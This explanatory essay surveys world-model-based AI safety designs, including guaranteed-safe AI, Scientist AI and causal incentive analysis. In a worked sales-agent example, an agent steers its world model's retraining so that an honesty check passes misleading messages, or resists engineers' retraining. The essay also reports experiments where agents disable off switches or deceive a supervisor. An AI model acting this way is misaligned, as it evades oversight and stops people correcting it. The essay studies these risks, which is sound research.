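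The cost labels also determine what the constraint means. A simulator has the position of every obstacle, so it can label collisions correctly. Nobody observes a customer's false belief directly, so the sales agent's engineers might label a message deceptive whenever the customer later complains. The model would then learn to predict complaints, and it would predict zero cost for misleading a customer who never finds out. This mistake comes from the engineers' choice of labels, not from the planner.

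### LeCun's separate modules

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a more thorough separation in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, a cost module scores those states, and the actor revises its proposal to lower the cost. Part of the cost module is hard-wired, so learning cannot change it. Another part, a trainable critic, predicts the hard-wired part's future output.

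The world model learns by predicting observations, with no reward in its basic loss. LeCun's preferred form is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns observations into lists of numbers, and the model predicts the encoding of what comes next rather than its pixels. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every observation the same encoding, so the training objective also requires the encodings to stay informative. The encoder can still drop details that are hard to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree, and it could drop a customer's private belief for the same reason.

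Taking reward out of the loss keeps the planner's success from shaping the ontology, but it doesn't ensure that the ontology contains the variables a constraint depends on. LeCun suggested that designers could train extra outputs to predict variables they know to be relevant. Designers with data on the constraint variables could use these outputs to make the encoder keep those variables.

Even a hard-wired cost module can start to score the same situation differently if further training changes how the encoder represents that situation in the module's input. The reward function in the earlier two-state example changed its scores in the same way.

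LeCun's design also has a configurator, which adjusts the other modules, including the world model, to suit the current task. This lets one world model serve many purposes, but it also gives the configurator, which serves the task, some control over what the model represents. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to direct the other modules. If it learned from success at tasks, the training of the world model and the planner would again be coupled through it.

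Later systems use parts of this design. For V-JEPA 2 (2025), Meta's researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor of the effects of actions. The robot plans by searching for actions whose predicted result comes closest to the encoding of a goal image. DINO-WM (2024), which LeCun co-authored, plans in a similar way with an encoder that other researchers had trained on general images.

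Both systems fixed their variables before the planner had a task and trained on existing recordings. This keeps the world model more separate from the planner's aims than Dreamer does. But neither system includes LeCun's hard-wired cost module or any separate constraint, so neither has been used to test whether such general-purpose encodings preserve what a prohibition refers to.

### A verifier that learns with the agent

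In a research agenda titled *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that an agent learn its policy and a formally analysable world model together rather than separately. He argues that a fixed model and a one-off check will fail in a changing environment. The verifier would be "a co-evolving module" instead of an external auditor. When the margin of safety shrinks, it could reject a policy update, request more data or refine the model.

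Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that must deliver packages without hitting anyone. The robot learns the main corridor and then finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data contain none of the forklifts that drive through it. A verifier that tracks where the model is reliable can mark the route as uncertified. Delgrange also derives the reward from the specification, so collisions affect the reward, and a model that preserves the reward must also represent collisions.

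One part of the proposal risks coupling the world model to the planner. In an unfamiliar environment, a language model would write both a candidate specification and a program that serves as the world model, and the verifier would check the program against the specification. Delgrange suggests rewarding the language model when verification succeeds and penalizing it when the verifier finds a counterexample. But if the program leaves out the forklifts, the verifier can't find collisions with them, so the program may well pass more easily than one that includes them. Unless a separate score for accuracy outweighs this advantage, training would favor permissive ontologies. Delgrange does call for continuously measuring the error between the model and the environment, which would help if the forklifts appear in the data.

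### Is a guaranteed-safe world model feasible?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. It first replies that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The paper suggests deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before continuing, which keeps n small.

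This calculation needs a trustworthy ε that covers errors relevant to the constraint. Engineers who estimated ε from the response model's sales forecasts would get a misleadingly low value. The same problem affects run-time monitoring, which the paper and Ammann both recommend. A monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions would flag the warehouse robot's forklifts but not the sales agent's results.

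The paper's second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is a fair argument about predictive accuracy, but it does not show that such a model would be interpretable or would describe the world in the terms the constraint uses. The paper acknowledges the problem for models of people, since an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence.

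Its solution is to have the model list a range of possible human behaviours and to require safety under all of them. This can be very restrictive. If the sales agent's model includes the possibility that any customer might misread any message, both the honest plan and the misleading one fail the safety requirement, and the agent earns nothing. Designers can also use more rigorous models for machinery and less rigorous ones for social interactions, but a ban on deception depends almost entirely on the less rigorous models.

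The third reply seems the most persuasive. Every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and an explicit world model at least lets people see which beliefs they are relying on. The paper adds that a world model may be much simpler than a good policy, as the rules of chess are simpler than skilled play, and so easier to inspect. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, a short overview of the approach, notes that it avoids having to elicit what an AI system internally knows but does require solving the problem of ontology. Human auditors would have to notice that a variable is missing, which is harder than checking the variables already in the model.

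Formal proofs have worked well in narrower settings. Ammann cites a US defence research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI can reduce that effort, but people would still need to judge what to model.

The designs differ most in who picks the model's variables and who gathers its data:

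| Design | What trains the model | Who picks its variables | Who gathers its data | Who checks the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI, level 3 | Expert modelling, with or without machine learning | Experts, perhaps from machine proposals | Not specified | A separate verifier |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 thesis | Joint modelling by people and AI agents | People and AI agents, with human audit | Depends on the application | A proof checker, with monitoring at run time |
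| Dreamer | Errors in predicting observations, rewards and continuation | The learning rule | The actor | Nobody |
| SafeDreamer, planning version | The same errors, plus errors in predicting costs | The learning rule, guided by cost labels | The planner and actor | The planner, using predicted costs |
| LeCun's 2022 design | Errors in predicting encodings | The learning rule, adjusted by the configurator | The agent, by observing and acting | The actor, using the cost module |
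| V-JEPA 2 | Errors in predicting encodings | The learning rule, before the task is set | People, through existing recordings | Nobody; the planner scores only distance to the goal |
| Delgrange's proposal | Interaction, with feedback from the verifier | The learning rule or a language model | The agent, partly steered by the verifier | A verifier that learns with the agent |

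## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in the consequences of its predictions?

Of the designs in the table, V-JEPA 2 comes nearest to full insulation, but it predicts only the results of a robot's actions. Bengio and colleagues want the same insulation for a general predictor that can answer questions about people, machines and the effects of its own answers. They call the proposal Scientist AI and are developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. They worry about implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A system could acquire it by imitating human writing or by being rewarded for pleasing people. Their 2026 paper sets out requirements, arguments and proofs for such a predictor but reports no experiments.

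### What the predictor should match

The predictor Q takes two statements, x and y, and returns the probability of y given x. A statement is a sentence that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what a starting set of beliefs, the prior P₀, becomes after taking account of a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

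The prior assigns probability to causal models written as programs, ideally more to shorter ones. The training objective J must be zero when Q equals Pₙ and positive otherwise. Once people have fixed the prior and the data, each query therefore has one correct answer, which doesn't depend on the effects of giving it. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in this sense. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad.

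The variables are sentences, so one of them can be "this customer believes the warranty lasts three years". The paper classes beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so the predictor can only infer their probability from other evidence. This is an improvement on the sales agent's response model, which had no variable for the customer's beliefs. The paper assumes that, with enough data and computation, the trained predictor will give the sentence its intended meaning.

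### Separating claims from facts

Before training, a step called contextualization turns every source into either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. A communication act records that somebody said something, with the source, venue and date. Most text becomes a communication act. The record "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is true even though the claim inside it is false. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine the internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A predictor trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who write such text, without necessarily coming to treat their claim as true.

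This rewriting alone would produce a good model of what people say. To model what is true, the predictor has to be trained to treat the truth of each claim as a latent variable, a hidden quantity it infers, whenever it explains why somebody made the claim. Bengio and colleagues expect most of the explanation to come from facts. If a compound really has some property, that one fact explains what many laboratories and textbooks say about it, whereas a model that treats each statement as an unexplained event has to account for them one at a time. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, contextualization also removes the incentive to imitate goal-directed or deceptive writing.

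For the sales agent, a customer's message "Great, three years of cover" would be evidence about what the customer believes. The case is harder when a customer misunderstands and writes nothing, but a predictor trained on a wide range of text could have learned from other text how people read warranty wording.

Nobody has yet supplied an algorithm for contextualization. The paper only lists requirements for it and accepts that it will sometimes mislabel records. The paper also rules out starting from an ordinary pretrained language model, except as an experiment, so a full version would need its own pretraining.

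### What training may not reward

Requirement 3.36 applies the ban on rewarding consequences to the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the predictor. It covers "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences. The coupled loss ℓ(m) − λV*(m) uses the value that the planner expects, which is a predicted consequence, so it breaks the requirement at any positive λ, even if the agent never sends a message.

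The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalize it for giving the wrong probability of a bank run, but not for setting one off. The paper suggests one way to build this in:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first term fits beliefs about the data and their causes. The second uses those beliefs to make forecasts. The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps the second term's training signal from changing the beliefs, so an error in a forecast can change only the forecast. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this construction also meets the formal version of the requirement. Outcomes that people observe after deployment may enter the dataset of a later training run as ordinary records, which would give a planner a way to influence that run. A later section examines this problem.

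### Relabelling the future

Requirement 3.36 depends on the word "because", which makes it hard to check. The paper therefore offers a mathematical version based on swapping futures that are indistinguishable under the prior.

We can imagine a fair coin that somebody will toss after deployment, then swap heads and tails in every possible future while leaving the past unchanged. If a training rule favours predictors whose answers make heads more likely, the swap changes which predictors it favours. But the swap doesn't change how a rule ranks predictors if the rule only compares them with the posterior.

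Definition 5.1 collects all such swaps. Each is an invertible map σ from possible worlds to possible worlds that preserves the prior probability of every event and changes nothing in the past. Write σy for the statement that y becomes after the swap. Under Definition 5.2, a predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every σ and every pair of queries that the system can express. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives Q and its relabelled twin σQ the same score. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

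The posterior passes this test because σ leaves the dataset, which lies in the past, unchanged and preserves every prior probability from which the posterior is computed. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly fail because its errors are not symmetric. The paper therefore imposes the symmetry on the objective and the training process, not on each intermediate predictor. Bengio and colleagues concede that the property is hard to verify from outside and that its exact relation to Requirement 3.36 needs more study. They argue, but do not prove, that an objective that rewards particular outcomes would break the symmetry.

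### The random walk

Example 5.6 applies the definition to a marker on a number line. The marker starts at 0 and moves one place left or right at each step. The predictor first announces the probability that the next move will be to the right. The announcement influences the move, so that any announced probability between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the real probability.

Every announcement in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any one of them. A predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above 5. All its forecasts would be accurate, and the marker would drift to 5 and stay near it.

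Now swap left and right in every future. Position 2 becomes position −2, a move to the right becomes a move to the left, and an announced probability q becomes 1 − q. The prior gives both versions the same weight, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

The steering predictor violates the equation at z = 2. It announces 3/4 at both 2 and −2, but the equation requires its announcement at 2 to be 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. An invariant predictor must match any pull towards 5 with an equal pull towards −5 on the other side, so it cannot bring the marker to 5 from every position.

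The paper states two limits. The symmetry doesn't stop a predictor from steering towards a target that the swap leaves in place. For example, a predictor that announces 1/4 to the right of 0, 3/4 to the left and 1/2 at 0 will push the marker towards 0 and still pass the test. The protection also depends on how many swaps turn an event into a distinct counterpart that the system can express as a query, which the paper doesn't analyse.

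The sales agent shows why the second limit matters. Suppose a random draw gives one of ten equally likely values, and the customer buys on 1, 2 or 3. Swapping 3 with 8 preserves all the probabilities, but it turns "the customer buys" into "the draw was 1, 2 or 8", which no ordinary sentence describes. If the system cannot express that query, the swap does not constrain its sales forecasts. Outcomes such as sales and injuries mostly lack the mirror image that left and right have, so the formal symmetry probably constrains forecasts about them much less than the random walk suggests.

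The result also depends on a prior that gives all possible announcements equal probability. According to a footnote, a prior that put all its probability on one self-consistent set of announcements would make that set invariant, whatever outcomes it steered towards.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with a neutral objective, training could by accident produce a predictor that does harm. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability of this.

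People first name a harmful event H. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H. If release raises p from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 withholds the answer. If release raises p only to 1.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.18, and the guardrail releases the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, with this guardrail in place, its whole deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering.

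The theorem sorts predictors into bands with similar values of J and states that, at any step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialization. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common within any band, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. The proof is only a weighted average over the bands, so the bound depends entirely on these two factors.

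| Part of the argument | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The bound follows from the two factors | Proved |
| Some finite C_bad exists | Required |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of any reward for consequences |
| R_shell is small | Argued from how many errors a harm would need |
| The posterior with its guardrail stays within A_safe | Assumed |
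| Sentences have their intended meaning | Assumed |

The case for a small R_shell relies on harm requiring many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually over 100 critical turns each, it would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

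An appendix replaces the heuristic with a bound for each band:

share of dangerous predictors ≤ exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

Here d is roughly the number of separate queries, and Ψ measures how quickly harmful patterns become rare as d grows. N counts the harmful patterns, K_μ measures how far initialization favours them, and K measures how well the features visible to training, such as gradient sizes, happen to distinguish them. The authors expect dΨ to be much larger than the other terms, but acknowledge that dΨ can shrink sharply if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

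Independence could fail if the ontology is permissive. If a predictor has the narrow concept of belief described earlier, limited to what customers say outright, a single fault can cause all 10,000 errors. The paper considers such a "systematic semantic collapse" and replies that the predictor would count as dangerous, would be rare within its band, and would lose accuracy on paraphrases and contradictions. That answer is reasonable if the posterior has the right concept. But the definition of "dangerous" uses Pₙ to measure harm, so if the posterior has the same narrow concept, the predictor matches its target and doesn't count as dangerous.

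LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The bound doesn't show that more accurate predictors are less often dangerous, since it is the same for every band of accuracy. A separate result about the limit of unlimited computation supports the claim better. As the predictor Q approaches the posterior Pₙ, its deployment risk approaches that of Pₙ behind its guardrail, regardless of C_bad. This supports the claim only if the posterior's risk is acceptable, which the guardrail cannot ensure by itself, because many small increases in risk can each pass it and still add up.

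Researchers could try to refute the claim about R_shell by sampling predictors with similar losses and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would count against the claim, but finding none would not establish it.

### What the argument leaves out

The argument covers only harm caused by the predictor departing from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues exclude cases where someone engineers the prior or the data so that the posterior itself steers towards harm. They also exclude hazards that the data do not reveal, since even without such tampering, the posterior will underestimate them. Agentic scaffolds, which are programs that call the predictor to choose actions, need their own safety case. The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, adversarial queries, and interactions between several predictors.

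The sales agent is such a scaffold. The predictor it consults can be entirely disinterested while the agent pursues sales as hard as before.

### Who proposes the concepts?

The predictor cannot consider every possible sentence when it answers a query, so a second learned component, the Explainer, proposes a few latent statements that seem relevant. The predictor assigns them probabilities and averages over them. During training, these proposals also determine which unobserved statements receive a training signal. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as "an independent source of truth". Its proposals also leave a readable record, which should make a goal harder to conceal, though the paper acknowledges that some internal representations may never be expressed in words.

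In their March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues call the corresponding component a generator. They write that it need not meet "the same high safety standards" as the part that estimates probabilities, and compare the pair to an untrusted prover and a trustworthy verifier. They argue that it doesn't matter if the generator sometimes produces self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator judges them neutrally.

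A verifier that can reject a bad argument may still fail to detect a missing concept. Neither document discusses whether the generator could influence the choice of ontology, so the following is an inference from how the two components work.

Suppose a message has a 60% chance of giving the customer a false belief, which leads to harm half the time, and is otherwise harmless. The probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If the Explainer proposes "the customer is in a hurry" instead of the false belief, an exact posterior still gives 30%, because averaging over any set of latent statements leaves the total unchanged. But a real predictor only approximates the posterior. If it has rarely had to reason about beliefs, it might estimate the risk at 5% for customers in a hurry and 3% for the rest. If the two groups are the same size, the overall estimate is 4%, and the message passes a check that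 allows up to 10%.

How serious this is depends on how the component that makes the proposals is trained. In the July paper, Q means the full prediction, including any averaging over the Explainer's proposals, so the natural reading is that the ban on rewarding consequences applies to the Explainer too. If designers took the looser standard as permission to train a generator on user approval or completed sales, the generator could learn to leave out concepts that block profitable plans. The planner's success would then influence the working ontology even though the estimator's training was neutral.

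The paper already contains part of a remedy. When somebody asserts a claim, the Explainer's proposals must include the possibility that the claim is true. Designers could add a similar rule for constraints, so that any query about a message to a customer must cover what the customer will believe. More computation should also shrink the error, since the error is a gap between the predictor and its target.

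### Can aims arise without a reward?

Years before the 2026 paper, the AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Evan Hubinger disagreed about whether purely predictive training is enough to prevent manipulation. Byrnes distinguished guesses about answers that already exist from guesses about the future. A language model in training guesses the next word of an existing text. Nothing it does can change that word, so training gives it no reason to influence the world. But a system that learns from whether its forecasts came true could sometimes score better by making them come true.

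Byrnes also thought the method of updating the model mattered. If running one variant of a model corrupted the computer's memory and lowered the variant's recorded loss, trial and error would keep that variant because its score improved. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, works from the intended formula for the loss, so it has no tendency to reinforce the corruption.

Hubinger replied that a model can end up with aims that training never selected for. He expected deception mainly because a deceptive model may be a simple way to do well in training, and learning methods tend to find simple solutions. A solution can be simple for reasons unrelated to its effects on the world, and those effects can still be very bad.

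Byrnes accepted that this could happen to a robot that has to negotiate with suppliers and repair itself. Such a robot needs to plan in the real world anyway, and a simple aim might then be enough to direct the planning. Guessing fixed answers requires no such planning, so he expected a model without it to be simpler and just as accurate. But he called this a low-confidence hunch and acknowledged that a model with the abilities prediction needs, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies, might need little more to be able to plan. Hubinger confirmed that this was essentially his own objection.

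The forum discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* contains a similar disagreement. One side holds that the model that best predicts the data probably pursues outcomes, because such models are more general than collections of heuristics. The other answers that developers obtain predictors by fitting past observations and extrapolating, which involves no captive agent that must be persuaded to predict accurately.

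Byrnes's reply is harder to rely on for Scientist AI, because its predictor has to forecast what agents will do and what would follow from its own answers, which requires many of the mechanisms used in planning. Bengio and colleagues agree that an inner optimizer, meaning a goal-seeking process inside the trained network, could arise without a reward. They answer that it would still have to produce a rare, coordinated pattern of errors to do harm. In their terms, Hubinger's objection is that simple aims could make such patterns common, either at initialization, which would raise R_shell, or through a bias in training, which would raise C_bad. Not rewarding the predictor for consequences is a reason to expect a small C_bad, but it does not affect how many simple networks happen to have aims.

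### Objections to Scientist AI

One critic on an AI safety forum has questioned whether a system that never acts can learn causes. Observed correlations often fit several causal explanations, and experiments are the usual way to choose between them. The 2026 paper relies on causal assumptions in its prior and on data that include other people's experiments. It also rules out causes that come after their effects. It acknowledges that some causal models will still be indistinguishable. When two theories fit the evidence equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues say, the system averages over them and has no drive to run the experiment that would distinguish them.

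The critic also expects such a system to lose to agents that explore. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or audited code can run searches and use tools, then feed the results to the predictor as context. But their argument would not cover a predictor trained on feedback from its own actions. If the best performance requires that kind of training, their system would be at a competitive disadvantage. The paper reports no measurements on this question.

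The same critic points out that asking how to cure cancer might produce a plan that includes building an AI agent, with the dangers that agents bring. The predictor only gives probabilities, so a generator or scaffold would have to write the plan, and the guardrail could block it. This works only if the predictor detects the danger and someone has included it in H.

The objection most relevant to ontology first arose over an earlier theorem from the same research programme and concerns realizability, the assumption that the set of models under consideration contains a correct one. A separate forum post argues that establishing this for open-ended settings amounts to checking that the world model is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. The 2026 paper also requires its class to contain a correct model. It defends this assumption on the grounds that the class includes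 anything people can write in language, mathematics or code, and so every known scientific theory. This makes it plausible that the class contains an adequate description, but it doesn't ensure that a finite dataset will give that description much weight, or that the predictor will use its concepts when the guardrail queries it about harm.

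## Does the planner still have a reason to change an insulated world model?

Suppose the sales agent's engineers insulate the world model perfectly, retraining it every month on new records using predictive error alone. The agent will still plan next month with whatever model the training produces, and the check will rely on that model's descriptions, so next month's sales depend on which model it is. This dependence gives the planner a reason to change the model. Insulation doesn't remove that reason, because it only stops the planner's success from influencing the model's training.

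### Finding incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which of these influences exist. It consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximize, and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

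These diagrams give a simple test for the instrumental control incentive defined earlier, which is the gain an agent can get by influencing a particular variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive for a variable X if and only if a chain of forward-pointing arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility

In the recommender example, posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. Designers can break this chain by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still gains by choosing posts that suit the user. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user, for instance because the model was trained to predict clicks on each post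 offered alone.

The path test can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. The test also does not measure an incentive's strength, and it can wrongly rule out an incentive if designers overlook a causal route. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a 2024 follow-up, proves that the same graphical criteria apply to intention as the paper defines it. If no path leads from a decision to an outcome, the agent cannot cause that outcome, intentionally or otherwise.

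For the sales agent, the path is

this month's action → data → next month's model → permitted plans → next month's sales

The insulated loss governs the second arrow, from data to model. It cannot remove that arrow without stopping the model from learning. The first arrow, from the agent's actions to the data, exists if the agent can affect the records at all, for example by steering customers towards channels where they never write back.

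Some reasons for influencing a model are harmless. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) separates incentives for control from incentives for information. In the paper's example, a system recommends a calorie intake based on a user's step count. The system could gain by getting the user to exercise more, which improves fitness directly. It could also gain from better firmware in the step counter, but only because its recommendations would then be better informed.

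An unconstrained planner's world model is like the step counter. It affects sales only by informing the planner's decisions, so the planner's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. An outside check adds another route, because the model's description affects the check's verdict, which affects the message that goes out and therefore sales. This route bypasses the planner's decision, so a less informative model can now be more useful to the planner. This is an inference from the path test, and it agrees with the earlier calculation, in which an unconstrained agent gained nothing by switching to the response model.

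### Preserving a model or ignoring its changes

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a planner's incentive to change its own predictive model, but in a setting without a separate constraint. It considers agents whose reward depends on how their model represents the world. Such a reward is meant to stop agents from fooling their sensors. An agent rewarded for what its camera shows could tape a picture of a diamond over the lens, but a good model would still represent the diamond as missing.

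The reward then depends on how the model encodes its beliefs. Switching to a model with a different encoding can make the same reward function encourage the opposite behaviour, as in the earlier two-state example. An agent might work towards something this month and undo it the next. The paper calls this time-inconsistency and compares two ways of planning with it.

An agent can take the change into account. It evaluates future states with its present model but expects its future actions to come from the later model. The diagram then contains this path:

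action → later model → later action → later state, as the present model judges it → reward

According to Claim 8, such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, because a later planner with the same model will pursue the same ends. Or it could ensure that the reward function changes along with the model, so that the new encoding still gets the right reward.

The other kind of agent ignores the change and plans as if its present model would choose all its future actions. The later model therefore affects nothing in the agent's calculation. According to Claim 9, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model.

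Both claims assume a fixed reward function and a private model, meaning one that affects the outside world only through the agent's actions. If the sales agent's company also ordered stock based on the model's forecasts, the model would not be private. The planner could then gain from a model that forecast high demand, even if the planner ignored the model's effect on its own future choices.

### Constraint as value and constraint as outside check

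The paper does not cover constrained planners, but applying the path test to one shows that the direction of the incentive depends on where the constraint is.

Suppose the sales agent currently plans with the belief model, and retraining has a 10% chance of producing the response model. The agent can take an action that costs 0.5 and raises this chance to 60%. If an outside check will judge next month's plans using next month's model, the expected values are

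do nothing: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3

steer: 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.3

Steering gains 1. In general, it is worthwhile whenever the increase in probability, multiplied by 3, exceeds what the action gives up, so an action that gives up 0.5 has to raise the probability by more than about 17 percentage points. The training loss affects this calculation only through its effect on the probabilities.

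Now suppose the constraint is part of what the planner values today. The planner then evaluates next month's message with today's belief model, which represents the false belief that the misleading plan would cause. For simplicity, let a misleading message count as 0. Doing nothing is then worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and steering is worth only 2.3. If the planner could instead give up 0.5 to guarantee that the belief model survives, that would be worth 6.5, so it has a reason to protect the model, as in Claim 8.

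Counting a violation as 0 treats the constraint as a penalty. A planner that let no gain outweigh a future violation would have a much stronger reason to protect the model, and might do whatever it took to eliminate the 10% risk, including preventing its engineers from retraining the model.

In both versions, the planner benefits from making next month's planner serve this month's objective. Keeping the belief model achieves this if the objective includes honesty. But if the objective is only sales and honesty is imposed from outside, the belief model is an obstacle.

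Making the constraint part of the planner's values is therefore safe only if the current model is right. An agent that starts with the response model would judge the misleading plan acceptable and would have a reason to prevent the belief model from replacing the response model. Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI put the check outside the planner, which avoids having to trust the planner's values. But if the check's model learns from data that the planner can affect, the planner's actions can still influence its reward through that model.

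An agent might have such an incentive but be unable to act on it. The sales agent's world model may not represent its own retraining, and if it doesn't, planning will not reveal the benefit of steering that retraining. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* leaves open whether acting on an instrumental goal requires advanced causal reasoning. An agent that learns by trial and error from several months of sales could pick up a habit that tends to precede permissive models without predicting why the habit helps.

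### How learning agents respond to supervision

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested a related case in which a supervisor could replace the actions that agents chose. The supervisor did not use a learned world model, so the experiments show only how agents respond to an outside constraint.

In one test, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulation, completing the task properly earned 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1. In the real task, the same behaviors earned 2 and 3. If the agent entered the real task, the supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort the real task, which earned −3.

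Two further tests used small grids. In one, the agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it from reaching its goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small immediate reward, after which it often moved at random.

| Learning method | Behaviour in the oversight test | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Enters the real task, would exploit in both, and is stopped | No | Yes |
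| Virtual Sarsa | The same | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits it | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves properly in simulation and exploits the real task | Yes | No |

The differences come from what each method assumes about the next action. Q-learning values a situation as if the agent could take its best action next, even when the supervisor will override that action. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's own policy would choose. Neither method gives the agent a reason to evade supervision. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so it learns to avoid situations in which the supervisor intervenes. Evolution strategies compare the total reward of whole policies, and they found the highest-reward policy, which deceived the supervisor.

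Steering towards a permissive world model resembles what Empirical Sarsa did, since it moves the agent into a future where the constraint interferes less. A planner that used Q-learning would not have this reason to steer the world model, because Q-learning ignores the constraint. But it would keep proposing the misleading message, and safety would depend entirely on the check. Langlois and Everitt see an advantage in this, because the agent's attempts show the overseer the flaw in its reward.

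The methods that led agents to leave the off switch alone also led them to drink the whisky, because an agent that ignores changes to its future actions ignores harmful changes too. Designers can sometimes make the agent account for a harmful change by treating that change as part of the environment. They might have the sales agent ignore deliberate retraining but plan around accidental corruption of its model, provided they can tell the agent which is which.

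Some common training methods do not, by default, make an agent indifferent to overrides. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls an agent safely interruptible if it neither seeks nor avoids interruption. It lists policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language-model agents on outcomes, among those that lack this property, though a simple modification sometimes provides it.

### What the remedies cost when the model improves

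The sales agent's best choice depends on how next month's model is handled. In the table, "guard" means giving up 0.5 to ensure that the belief model survives.

| How next month counts | Do nothing | Steer | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check uses next month's model | 7.3 | **8.3** | 6.5 |
| Planner judges the outcome by today's model | 6.3 | 2.3 | **6.5** |
| Outside check uses a saved copy of today's model | **7** | 6.5 | 6.5 |
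| Planner assumes the model won't change | **7** | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Planner counts only this month's results | **0** | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Saving a copy of today's model is the more robust way to apply it to future plans. If retraining produces the response model, the planner may propose the misleading message, but the saved belief model still describes the false belief, so the check rejects the message. The later model no longer affects which plans are permitted, so the planner can't get a plan permitted by changing it.

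The saved copy does not improve when the working model does. An updated working model might learn that customers misread a phrase, but the check would still use the saved copy and go on approving it. The saved copy may also have no way to describe a new kind of plan, such as a voice call. Someone would then have to reject the plan or translate it into the copy's terms, which raises the difficulties de Blanc found. Engineers will eventually want to replace the copy, and a planner that looks far enough ahead gains from influencing the new one.

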